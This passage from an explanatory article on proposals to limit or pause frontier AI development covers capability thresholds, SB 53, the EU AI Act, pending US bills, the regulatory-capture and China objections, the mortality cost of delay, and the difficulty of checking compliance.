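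Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to improve by training a model for a particular test. But the score depends on which text the developer uses, so companies would have to agree on a text and keep it out of their training data. The score also misses much of what a model learns later in training, such as how to use tools or work for days at a time. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity can be used to rank models but not to measure how far any of them exceeds human intelligence, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

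OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Montreal Protocol specified its limits and who would check compliance from the start, and soon added rules for handling violations.

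### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no law limits how fast AI can be developed, but some laws regulate developers in other ways. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce the models' risks.

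American federal AI policy relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.

Members of Congress have gone further in two bills, neither of which is law. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that in July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

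The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders support legislation. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that he could veto a bill. Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

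### Who would benefit from the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Costly rules may protect a large company, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's principles. He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

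The usual reply is that rules can exempt small companies. If the law applied only to companies training frontier models, a start-up making accounting software would have nothing to report. The waiting period would also burden Anthropic more than a company with no frontier model to delay. This reply addresses the complaint about start-ups better than the one about officials, who could favour a company or abuse the power to block a model. Letting courts review decisions and making officials publish their reasons would reduce that danger, as it does for medicines, but would not remove it.

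Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI suspects Anthropic of the opposite fault. According to Common Dreams, he said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If so, Anthropic's lobbyists were working for weaker rules while Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in favour of strong ones. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

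### Losing ground to China

The objection about China influences American officials the most, and Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. Amodei answers that the United States should instead protect its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad and protecting American models from theft and copying. Companies could then use some of the lead to be more careful. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does.

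This reply works for modest delays. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a 60-day wait would use up a sixth to a third of it, and less if researchers did other work in the meantime. But the wait applies to every new generation of models, so the lost time could add up unless China faced similar limits or fell further behind.

The Montreal Protocol suggests that trade controls can also encourage countries to join an agreement. Its members refused to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty but let any country join, which gave outsiders a reason to accept the rules. The United States could similarly offer to relax its chip controls on China in return for limits that both countries could inspect. Controls meant only to preserve a US lead give China no reason to accept limits, and may push it to build its own chips faster.

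### Delaying cures

A slower pace could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die each day. If advanced AI would eventually halve that rate, delaying it by 60 days would mean about five million deaths that it could have prevented, or about 0.06% of the people now alive. If every death counts equally, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.06 percentage points (about one in 1,600) to be worthwhile.

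Someone who puts the total risk at 10% could easily believe that two months of study would achieve that much. But if the total risk is one in 10,000, even removing it completely would save fewer people than would die because of the delay. The sums also depend on the death rate being halved, which is uncertain. Amodei's delay applies only to research on future models, so doctors and biologists could keep using existing ones in the meantime.

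### Checking compliance

Even people who want limits doubt that anyone could enforce them yet. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that proposed federal rules relied on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that did not exist. Building the means to apply good rules would take years, much longer than writing them.

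Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that approving models one at a time would fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They think companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but gives the regulator little information. He thinks evaluators working inside the companies are part of the solution. Six researchers from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. If the company gives them enough access, they can see things that never reach a written report.

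The waiting period is more practical than a rule that depends on measuring intelligence or alignment. An evaluator with access to a company's records could check whether it had used a new model for research before day 60, without knowing how dangerous the model was. The waiting period would still be hard to enforce in a country that refused to admit evaluators.

Governments could also spend more on the problem. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which is what Anthropic took in about every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026.
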